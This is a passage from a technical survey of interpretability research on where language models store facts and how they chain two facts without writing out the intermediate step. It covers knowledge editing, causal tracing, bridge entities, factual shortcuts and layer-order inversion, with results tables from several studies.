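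Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information added in several others. In GPT-J, edits made with ROME achieved an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. If so, many layers could store a fact, even if the model normally uses only some of them.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any necessary transformation, which could explain why edits at layer 6 succeed so often. This less obviously explains why ROME also works at layers 17, 21 and 25, since the primary paths in LLaMA and Qwen usually end much earlier. The models are different, but overriding seems the simpler explanation for these late edits. The replacement test in LLaMA and Qwen supports this explanation, because changing the subject's vectors after the primary path had ended almost always prevented the right answer.

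The layer where causal tracing locates a fact may change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports an example in which tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". If the layer depends on the wording, tracing is unlikely to identify one best layer for editing the fact.

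The best layer to edit may depend more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared using one fixed layer per model with using the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, the fixed layer succeeded on 98.7% of edits in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% for the individually chosen layers. On WikiBio, a dataset based on biographies, the gap was larger, at 82.6% against 89.0%, but choosing the layer by causal tracing did worse than either, at 68.9%.

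The mismatch also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of LLaDA. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because editing still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had declined.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a model holds information, using truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. They chose the 16 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Optimized edits to these heads worked about as well as finetuning the whole model, but so did optimized edits to 16 random heads. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than recalling a single fact, but the same problem applies to facts, because a component can control an answer even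 if the model normally gets that answer from somewhere else.

The location of an edit can matter more when the test is whether the edit lasts. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited facts in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They looked for MLPs that add facts to the subject's vectors, rather than choosing components only by their effect on the output. For athletes, these MLPs were in the layers where a classifier's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fastest.

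Finetuning only these MLPs produced more robust edits than finetuning the components found by causal tracing. The original answers were harder to recover through multiple-choice questions and less likely to return after the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Guo and colleagues suggest that methods based on the output tend to select components that extract the answer. Editing those components can change the model's output but leave the old fact in the subject's vectors, where the model can still retrieve it by another route.

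## Questions that chain two facts

Some questions need two facts in a row. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity. It is the attribute of the first fact and the subject of the second, but the question never names it. On the chained account, early layers find the bridge and later layers use it to look up the answer:

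bridge = recall(Dallas, state)

answer = recall(bridge, capital)

The second step needs the output of the first, as in a pipeline, even if each recall is a sum of several contributions. The experiments below test whether models work this way when they must answer immediately, without first writing "Texas".

### Why the second fact has to be stored deeper

A model sends a text through its layers once for each token it predicts. In "The capital of Texas is", the text names Texas, so the earliest MLPs can already start adding Austin to the vector for Texas. In the Dallas question, no vector represents Texas until the model has recalled that Dallas is in Texas. If that happens in layer 9, the link from Texas to Austin has to be available in layer 10 or later. The model can't use what the first nine layers store about Texas, because the text has already passed through them.

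A model that stored each fact only once, in its early layers, would therefore answer both single questions correctly but fail on the combined question. To chain the facts, it would need another copy of the second fact in later layers, or some way to send the bridge through the early layers again. Writing out the intermediate answer sends it through again, because once the model has written "Texas", the word is part of the text and passes through every layer, starting with the first.

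### Reading the bridge inside a model

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) and *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence for this order in pretrained models. According to Feng and colleagues, both placed the first recall in the early to middle layers at the subject's last token, and the second in the late layers at the prompt's last token. *Hopping Too Late* also tested why the chain often fails.

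Biran and colleagues built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a question if the model could answer it without the subject or without the first relation, for example when "The spouse of Imagine is" already produced Yoko Ono. For the main comparison, they used a few hundred questions that each model answered correctly and a similar number that it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

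They read each vector using Patchscopes, a method that inserts the vector into an unrelated prompt that asks for a description. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholder's vector with the one from "Imagine" and had the model continue the text. If it wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the vector encoded the bridge. The table shows how often this worked on correctly answered questions, and the average layer at which it first worked.

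| Model | Layers | Bridge at the subject's last token | Answer at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

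In all six models, the bridge appears before the answer, as the chained account predicts. But this order alone does not show that the answer depends on the bridge. In 25 to 54% of the correct cases, the researchers could not read the bridge at the subject. Patchscopes may have missed it, or the model may have taken a shortcut that never forms the bridge.

The bridge also has to reach the last token. Biran and colleagues tested for this by blocking attention from the last token to the subject over seven layers, projecting attention and MLP outputs onto the vocabulary, and using Patchscopes at the last token. At least one test detected the transfer in 78 to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers. Because this figure combines the three tests, it does not show how often blocking attention changed the answer.

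At the last token, the predicted word ranked first in MLP outputs more often than in attention outputs. In Llama 2 13B, it ranked first in 69% of correct cases for MLPs and 29% for attention, and MLPs also led in the other five models. Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with attention ahead by about two to one. The contrast fits the chained account, because attention can copy a single fact from an enriched subject, whereas the model still has to look up the second fact of a chain late. But the models also differ, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the contrast.

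### Back-patching

If a chain fails because the bridge arrives too late, giving the model more layers after that point should help. Back-patching does this without any training. The researchers run a prompt, save the vector at one position after layer s, and run the same prompt again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer t:

h(t) ← h(s), where t < s

The layers after t then process a vector that has already passed through them once. If the vector encodes John Lennon, early layers that store facts about him can now use it.

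Biran and colleagues applied back-patching to questions that models had answered incorrectly even though they could recall each fact separately. For 32 to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, it fixed 39% at the subject and 47% at the last token. The successful patches at the last token mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones, which suggests that the lower layers held knowledge the upper ones lacked.

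These percentages show what is possible if one chooses the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs to try, and some may produce the right answer by chance. Biran and colleagues therefore do not present back-patching as a practical method, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

The timing of the bridge gives weaker support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable, on average, at layer 8.9 in correct cases and layer 11.9 in failures. Late arrival may explain many errors, but the delay was smaller in three other models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

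### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example of a chain in a production model is the Dallas question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper used attribution graphs, a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). This method replaces a model's MLPs with a component that approximates them using more interpretable features, then traces how these features influence one another on a single prompt.

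In the graph for this question, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates other features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score of "Austin". A simplified version looks like this:

Dallas → Texas

Texas + capital → Austin

A graph of an approximate model is only a hypothesis about the real one, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features inside Claude. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than reading the bridge from a vector, because it shows that later steps use whichever U.S. state the model represents at that point.

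The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to features that promote "Austin", without passing through Texas. The model may have learned this association because the two cities often appear together. The two-step route through Texas and the direct route therefore both add to the support for "Austin". The swap does not show that the two-step route is necessary, since a strong California signal could override the direct route. Without the Texas signal, the direct route might still be enough to produce "Austin".

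### Where a new fact has to be stored

Finetuning tests the depth requirement more directly, because researchers can control which layers learn a new fact. Feng and colleagues finetuned OLMo-7B on new facts that each formed a chain with a fact the model already knew. In one set, the new fact came first in the chain. The model learned a statement like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then had to name the language spoken in John Doe's city. In the other set, the new fact came second. The model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

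Feng and colleagues describe three groups of components, which they call extractive structures when they work together. Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components prepare the input these need, and downstream components turn their output into the answer. To find a downstream component C, the researchers keep its pretrained weights but give it the input z′ that it would receive if all earlier layers had been finetuned:

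downstream score = R(C's output computed from z′) − R(pretrained model)

R again measures success on the question. A high score means the component did not learn the new fact but can process it. But an upstream component becomes more important once later layers have learned the fact, so its score compares the damage from removing the component before and after those layers learn it.

The scores for both kinds of question match the chained account. For questions about John Doe's language, downstream scores were high in late MLPs and attention heads at the last token, where the model can map Tokyo to Japanese. For questions about the mayor, upstream scores were high in early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name, where the model can map the temple to Tokyo.

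Freezing layers during finetuning tested this more directly. As described earlier, the model could recall the new fact perfectly after training with either its first 24 or its last 8 layers frozen. The table shows the average number of wrong options that ranked above the right one when the model had to chain the new fact with another.

| Layers frozen during finetuning | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
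|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

A fact is of little use as the first step if it is stored only in late layers, or as the second step if it is stored only in early layers. Freezing the early layers even improved performance when the new fact came second, perhaps because it forced more of the learning into the layers where that fact was needed. Feng and colleagues conclude that editing a fact at every depth should make it more widely usable.

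They also asked how models learn to chain facts. They hypothesized that a model learns this when it is trained on the consequence of a fact it has already learned, because it can then lower its loss by using the stored fact instead of memorizing the consequence separately. To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned a random animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger".

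Models trained on the facts first, or on facts and consequences mixed together, could later derive consequences from new "dax" facts. Models trained on all the consequences first were much worse at this, although they had learned every training sentence. The same difference appeared in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

A weight graft then tested whether the second stage of training had taught a general rule. Unlike dynamic weight grafting, which swaps weights token by token, it adds the weight change from one training stage to another model:

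W(graft) = W(other facts) + [W(facts, then consequences) − W(facts)]

The other model had learned facts that paired each person with a new random city. The graft would transfer the old answers if the change contained only memorized answers, but would produce the right animals for the new cities if it contained a rule from cities to animals. The average number of wrong options ranked above the new answers fell from 9.13 to 1.13. A control graft from a model trained on the consequences alone lowered it only to 8.38. The grafted model also favoured the old answers more than before, so training had produced both a rule and some memorized answers.

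### When the second fact is stored too early

Small models trained from scratch show what happens when a fact never reaches the later layers. In *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained transformers on single facts and on chains built from some of them. The models could answer new chained questions only after training continued long past the point at which they had learned the training set, a delayed improvement called grokking. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that this improvement did not extend to questions whose bridge had never served as a bridge in training. Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to the models needing a second copy of each fact in the later layers.

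Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined this failure in an 8-layer model. They trained it on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 chains, but 5% of the facts appeared only in isolation. The model learned all the single facts. It could eventually use an isolated fact as the first step of a chain, but accuracy stayed near chance whenever an isolated fact was the second step.

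The problem came after the first step. By layer 5, the model had found the bridge entity and represented it with a vector in a consistent format. Once the model could generalize, the researchers could replace this vector with one for the same entity from another fact, and the answer usually stayed the same.

The problem was in the upper layers. On a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only convert it into a prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear function could reproduce this conversion almost exactly. On a chained question, the upper layers have to combine the bridge with the second relation and look up a fact. Training never required them to do this for the isolated facts, so it did not push them to store those facts.

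Two experiments confirmed this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, using vectors for the subject and the relation as inputs. The model then did much better on the questions it had failed, although this training contained no chains. In the second, they made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that facts learned in the lower half were also available in the upper half. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. On sentences derived from Wikidata, a model of the same type reached 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

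This complete failure does not occur in pretrained models. OLMo-7B could use a newly learned fact as the second step without having seen it in a chain, evidently because ordinary finetuning also changed the late layers. But models of 7 to 8 billion parameters have a similar problem when a fact is placed only in early layers. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, edits MLPs at the subject. The models answered 30 to 58% of chained questions correctly when the edited fact came first, but only 6 to 12% when it came second.

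### The window for reading the bridge

The late layers may contain the second fact but fail to use it if the bridge arrives late or in the wrong form. To measure when the bridge has to arrive, Shi took a clean version of it, the vector for an entity such as Japan in the sentence "This is about Japan". Shi inserted this vector at one layer into a question that only describes the country, such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person, and checked whether the model could then recall a fact about Japan.

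| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without insertion | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Best accuracy with insertion | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Accuracy when the question names the bridge | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Layers where insertion works well | 2–10 | 0–10 | 6–12 |
| Layer where reading ends | 24 | 18 | 26 |

The models in these tests could not necessarily recall the second fact, so even naming the bridge gave low accuracy. Inserting the bridge in the early to middle layers recovered 60 to 90% of that accuracy. Inserting it in later layers had little effect, so the second step must begin using the bridge by about layer 10 or 12.

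To find where this reading ends, Shi took chained questions that the models answered correctly and blocked all later tokens from attending to the bridge from a given layer onward. The last row of the table gives the first layer at which the block could start with at least 90% of the answers staying correct. Later tokens therefore keep reading the bridge many layers after it is too late for a newly inserted one to be used. Starting the block in early layers removed only 40 to 48% of the correct answers, so more than half did not depend on reading the bridge at that position.

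The window fits the timing that Biran and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. In correct cases, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average, before the limit of about layer 10, while in failures it appeared at layer 11.9 on average. But the two studies used different questions and methods, and averages cannot show whether individual failures missed the window.

Shi then applied this to finetuned facts, which models often fail to use in chained questions. After learning that a person is now a citizen of Japan, a model may state this correctly but, when asked for the head of state of the person's country, name that of the old country. After finetuning, the three models could give 97 to 100% of the new facts when asked for them alone, and they could already give 86 to 91% of the second facts. But they correctly answered only 30% of 213 chained questions, compared with 51 to 54% of the same chains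 with the original facts.

Finetuning did not move the bridge's vector in Qwen2.5 any closer to the new country's vector. The model learned to output "Japan", but Japan was not represented where the second step reads it. The second step was largely intact, since accuracy on one form of the questions rose from at most 28% to about 55% when Shi replaced only the bridge's vector with the clean one for the new country. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

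To correct this during training, Shi added a penalty on the distance between the bridge's vector h and the clean vector e:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Another term kept the vectors for other people unchanged. This training raised accuracy on the 213 questions to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models achieved with their original facts. Shi also retrained Qwen2.5 in this way on first facts it already knew, and its accuracy on questions where it knew both facts rose from 75% to 89%. A poorly represented bridge therefore explains some ordinary failures too, but not all, because the unedited models answered only 57 to 68% of the 213 questions correctly even with a clean bridge inserted.

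These results seem to conflict with those from OLMo-7B, where finetuned facts worked almost perfectly as the first step. But Feng and colleagues ranked the right answer against a limited set of options, while Shi required the model to write it. Feng and colleagues also chose learning rates at which chaining worked most reliably. Old knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since Shi also tested invented people, for whom the model had no previous facts to overwrite. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of chained questions about them after ordinary finetuning and 49% with the added penalty, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge.

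### Losing the second step during training

A model can also learn to chain facts and then lose the ability, even though it can still recall each fact separately. Zhang and Chen found this in small transformers trained on two separate groups of 500 invented entities. The training set contained all the facts about both groups but chains from only the first, so chained questions about the second group tested whether the model had learned a general procedure.

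An ordinary 8-layer transformer and a model that ran the same four layers twice each answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly. Sharing weights was therefore not enough here, although it had helped in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason is that Zhang and Chen trained their models on only two chains for each fact in the first group, whereas Zhang and colleagues used about seven for each fact that appeared in chains.

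Zhang and Chen then built models that pass the predicted bridge to the second run as a token embedding, the vector the model would use for the entity if its name were in the text. When trained to predict only the final answer, the best two versions reached 98 to 100% accuracy. When the researchers passed on the internal vector instead, accuracy stayed below 4%, even though the first run still identified the right bridge in at least 99.9% of cases. Shi's results in larger models also suggest that the format matters, because the second step in those models needed the bridge in the form of an entity the model had read.

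Language models normally learn to predict every word, not just the answer. When trained this way, one of the two versions never learned to chain facts about the second group. The other version's accuracy peaked at an average of 78% but fell to 49% by the end. During the decline, it still recalled every individual fact and usually found the right bridge. Supplying the true bridge raised the final accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss had occurred in the second step.

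The decline seems to come from learning to predict the other words in chained sentences. In a variant with smoothed training targets, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100% when the answer was the only target in those sentences. Zhang and Chen do not know how the other targets damage the second step. Their models are tiny and read sentences in one fixed format, so it is unclear whether the same happens in large language models.

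### Facts in the prompt and larger models

Missing copies of facts cannot explain every failure, because models also perform poorly when the prompt contains every fact they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The test prompt gives the birth years of three people, such as Ann, and then links three more people to them, for example with a statement that Bob and Ann were born in the same year. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of". Random guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

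When the prompt stated the requested year directly, the models were 99 to 100% accurate. With the extra step, all except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, as would be expected if they chained the facts on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Their advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

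The test measures a different skill from recalling facts stored in weights, but it separates chaining from storage. Attention can look up a birth year in the prompt, so no late MLP needs to store it. The models still have to find the right person first and then use the result for a second search in later layers, which they had barely learned to do after pretraining on a trillion tokens. They were base models without further training on reasoning, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may learn the skill.

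Larger models are somewhat better at chaining stored facts. Qwen2.5 answered 54% of Shi's chains from its own knowledge at 7 billion parameters and 61% at 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model still had trouble chaining newly learned facts, reaching only 38% after ordinary finetuning. The Dallas example shows that a production model from 2024 could chain two common facts without writing the intermediate step. It does not show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 can do this, or whether they can do it with less familiar facts.

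## Reaching the answer without the intermediate fact

A model could complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" without ever representing Texas. The word "Dallas" might directly raise the logits of several Texan cities, while "capital" raises those of capitals. Austin would then come first because it gets support from both. This is the additive account applied to questions that need two or more facts. It does not rule out a chain, which may run alongside the direct associations and add its own support:

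z(Austin) = support through Texas + support from "Dallas" + support from "capital"

The dispute is about how large the first term is, and whether the model would still answer correctly without it.

### Factual shortcuts

A factual shortcut is a direct association between the first subject and the final answer, which a model can learn if the two often appear together in its training text. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" The intermediate step is to identify the CEO, but "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together 35,435 times in Wikipedia, so a model could answer without that step. Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump never appear together there, so a model has no such shortcut for a question about the head of state of Rivers's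 country.

The researchers checked 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing whether edited facts carry over to related questions. Each question requires combining two to four facts. For more than two thirds of the questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in Wikipedia. Shortcuts from subject to answer are therefore available, but this check doesn't show whether models use them.

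A model that relies on a shortcut should keep its answer when the intermediate fact changes. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and a researcher edits the host to France. When asked for the host continent, the model should now answer Europe if it first recalls the country, but still answer Asia if it associates the Olympics directly with Asia. Ju and colleagues made such edits in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. In 15 to 24% of cases, depending on the editing method, the model could state each individual fact correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to at least one of three wordings of the full question. In cases where the model failed on all three wordings, the subject and answer also appeared together more often, as expected if shortcuts were responsible.

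However, an unchanged answer may also come from a chain whose second step reads an outdated bridge entity. Shi found that finetuned models may state a new fact correctly while the vector that the second step reads still represents the old bridge. In models trained to represent the new bridge properly, putting the old one back lowered accuracy on chained questions from 51–53% to 12–31%.

Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. For questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than ten times, they zeroed the MLP neurons that most supported the original answer. In Llama 2, the share of cases with an old answer fell from 29–32% to 21–25%. In GPT-J, it fell by less than four percentage points. But these neurons could have supported the old answer either through the intermediate fact or through a shortcut, so the drop does not show that the model used one. A large increase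 in correct new answers would be better evidence, but the success rate never rose by as much as three percentage points.

### Leaving out the first relation

Another test removes the words that link the subject to the bridge, so the Dallas prompt would become "The capital of Dallas is". *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still answer some questions shortened in this way. The test changed the prompt but not the weights, so the model could still have recalled that Dallas is in Texas, although later work has described the test as removing the first fact. The paper illustrates the effect with a single case and gives no rate, and the effect was much weaker in a model with alignment training.

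Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, tested whether such answers bypass the bridge. They selected questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly even with the first relation left out, which Biran and colleagues would have discarded as possible shortcuts. When they edited the first fact and asked the full question, about 65% of the answers changed to match the edit. A pure association between subject and answer would not have changed, so many of these apparent shortcuts involved a chain. The other 35% could be shortcuts, or the edit could have failed to reach the second step.

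### Questions that exclude shortcuts

Invented facts offer a cleaner test, because no text from pretraining can link the subject to the answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models finetuned on invented facts recalled each one perfectly but combined them at chance level unless they wrote out their reasoning. This suggests that some success on real questions comes from associations between the subject and the answer. It doesn't rule out chaining, though, because finetuning may store the second fact where the model can't use it for the second step. Feng and colleagues had more success with chains that joined a new fact to one the model already knew.

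Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all of pretraining by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the training text also included two-step facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, while for a held-out group it contained only single facts. The researchers then finetuned the models on two-step questions about 75% of the first group and tested them on the rest of that group and on the held-out group.

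| Two-step text in pretraining | Accuracy, rest of first group | Accuracy, held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend out | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

The helpful sentences linked a person directly to the final answer. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1 to 2% for both groups, which fits this conclusion. The failure on the held-out group is weaker evidence, because it would also occur if training never stored those people's facts in the later layers, as in the 8-layer model that Zhang and colleagues studied.

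Even success on new combinations does not prove that a model takes two steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a one-layer model that answers two-step questions using a shortcut that mimics composition.

Larger models do better on real facts that seem unlikely to have a memorized link. The online post *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no cot* tests models on questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. Stronger models have since appeared. These scores suggest some form of composition, since few texts would mention Tesla's age at death alongside an element, but they do not identify the mechanism.

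### When no bridge is readable

The same model may use a chain for some questions and a direct route for others. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B ten examples of a task, such as matching films to their directors' birth years, and then a new item. They selected items for which the model could answer both single steps and the combined question. They then projected the model's internal vectors onto the vocabulary to look for the intermediate answer.

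When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word. For film questions, the birth year appeared with no readable sign of the director. In 82% of individual items, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second among all tokens at some point or never entered the top ten.

Khandelwal and Pavlick could largely predict the route from the vectors the model uses for its input and output tokens. Let e(x) be the input vector for an item and u(y) the output vector for its answer. In some tasks, one fixed vector t roughly connects the two for every item:

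u(y) ≈ e(x) + t

Tasks where this approximation worked better showed weaker signs of an intermediate answer, and this correlation explained 65% of the variation between tasks. A model may therefore treat a frequent combination of two relations as a single relation, as people do when they say "grandmother" instead of "mother of a parent".

The director could be encoded in a form that the projection cannot read, so a missing sign does not prove a direct route. When the researchers used Patchscopes instead, the relationship explained only 30% of the variation. Their prompts also never mentioned a director, which may have made a direct route more likely than in a question that spells out both steps. To test causation, they moved vectors between tasks that share a first step, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish or German. Moving them generally affected the answers more when the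 intermediate answer had been readable. Both routes therefore seem to be real, but the boundary between them is uncertain.

### Layer-order inversion

If each step depends on the previous one, the bridge should form before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that require two to four facts. The main comparison used only questions for which the model got both the final answer and every individual fact right.

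They read the vectors with the method from *Patchscopes* (2024), which Biran and colleagues had used to find John Lennon in the vector for "Imagine". The researchers inserted a saved vector into a second prompt and checked whether the model's continuation mentioned the bridge or the answer.

Liu and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. The table compares that layer for the first bridge, read at the subject's last token, with that layer for the final answer, read at the question's last token. The last column gives the share of Llama 3 questions in which the answer became readable before the bridge.

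| Facts in the question | GPT-J: bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: bridge | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| Three | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| Four | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

When Llama 3 answers four-fact questions, the answer appears at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and argue that it contradicts a strict chain. They report no inversion in two-fact questions, and the averages show none, but it occurred in more than a third of the individual questions. In GPT-J, the answer does not appear before the first bridge on average for any number of facts.

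Averages of earliest layers can mislead because each one covers only the questions in which that entity became readable. Suppose that in one question the bridge becomes readable at layer 4 and the answer at layer 10. In a second question, only the bridge becomes readable, at layer 12, and in a third, only the answer does, at layer 2. The averages are 8 for the bridge and 6 for the answer, although the bridge came first in the only question with both. The per-question figures avoid this problem, so the inversion in Llama 3 is not just an effect of averaging. However, they cover only the 42 to 56% of correctly answered questions in which both entities were readable.

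Chance matches are another problem. Liu and colleagues note that vectors from early layers can produce random text containing common countries or cities, some of which will happen to be the answer. They ran each reading three times. If each run had a 5% chance of a false match, the 15 runs across the first five layers would produce at least one in about 54% of questions. For four-fact questions, the earliest layer with a match at the subject's last token in Llama 3 averaged 4.37 for the subject, 5.61, 5.59 and 4.06 for the three bridges, and 4.64 for the answer. These values follow no clear order, so they may partly reflect chance matches.

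To reduce it, the researchers kept only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. The answer still came first in four-fact questions on Llama 3, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter.

The reading may also supply the entity, because the remaining layers keep processing the saved vector after it enters the second prompt. A vector that encodes only "PlayStation" might produce "Sony" because the model recalls the manufacturer during the second run. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can get from the vector to the entity, but not that the vector already contained it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this concern about methods that turn internal vectors into text.

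The order also depends on the choice of questions. Yao and colleagues used Patchscopes on two-fact questions in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, after removing possible shortcuts. On average, the bridge became readable at layer 6.3 at the token where the first step ends, and at layer 13.2 at the last token. The answer followed at layer 18.8, as expected if the model recalls the facts in a chain. In the two-fact MQuAKE questions, the answer appeared much earlier, at layer 10.11 on average. Associations could explain the earlier answers, although the two datasets and versions of the model differ in other ways too.

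### Probabilistic recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many possible facts in its early layers, and that attention in later layers extracts the relevant ones. They distinguish "vertical" recall, in which successive layers add facts at one token, from "horizontal" recall, in which the preceding words make a later fact available at another token. Horizontal recall can make the final answer available before the model has worked out every intermediate fact. They compare this early signal to an intuition that influences the final choice.

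They express the answer's probability as a sum over possible paths:

p(answer) ≈ p(chain) × p(answer | chain) + p(direct) × p(answer | direct) + other paths

The probability p(answer | chain) is the product of the probabilities of the chain's steps, so it shrinks as questions require more steps. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, the direct path succeeds 50% of the time, and the two paths have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With two steps, the chain contributes 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.45 and the direct path contributes 0.15. With four steps, the chain's contribution falls to 0.29. The direct path's share of the total therefore rises from a quarter to about a third, even though its contribution is still 0.15.

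This proposal allows for both chains and shortcuts, but unlike the additive account, it adds probabilities instead of logits. In the earlier example, each of the two sources alone gave the answer a probability of 17%, and together they gave it 80%. A weighted average of two paths at 17% would still be 17%. The experiments do not test which kind of sum describes the model better.

To test whether the early signal matters, Liu and colleagues saved the vectors from a run with noise added to the subject. They then inserted one of these vectors at a time into a normal run:

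effect = p(answer, normal run) − p(answer, with one noised vector)

In GPT-J, changing early-layer vectors at the question's last tokens did more damage than changing those at the subject, especially in longer questions. In Llama 3, changing them at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than at the subject. The two main findings therefore come from different models, since on average the answer appears before the first bridge only in Llama 3, and the early signal has a strong effect only in GPT-J.

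The effect in GPT-J also doesn't show that the early vectors contain the answer. Noise in the subject changes the last token's vector only through information that attention has moved there. That information could be the final answer, but it could also be the subject's identity, which later layers would need to reach the answer through a chain of steps, so the result fits both accounts.

### Changing the bridge and competing answers

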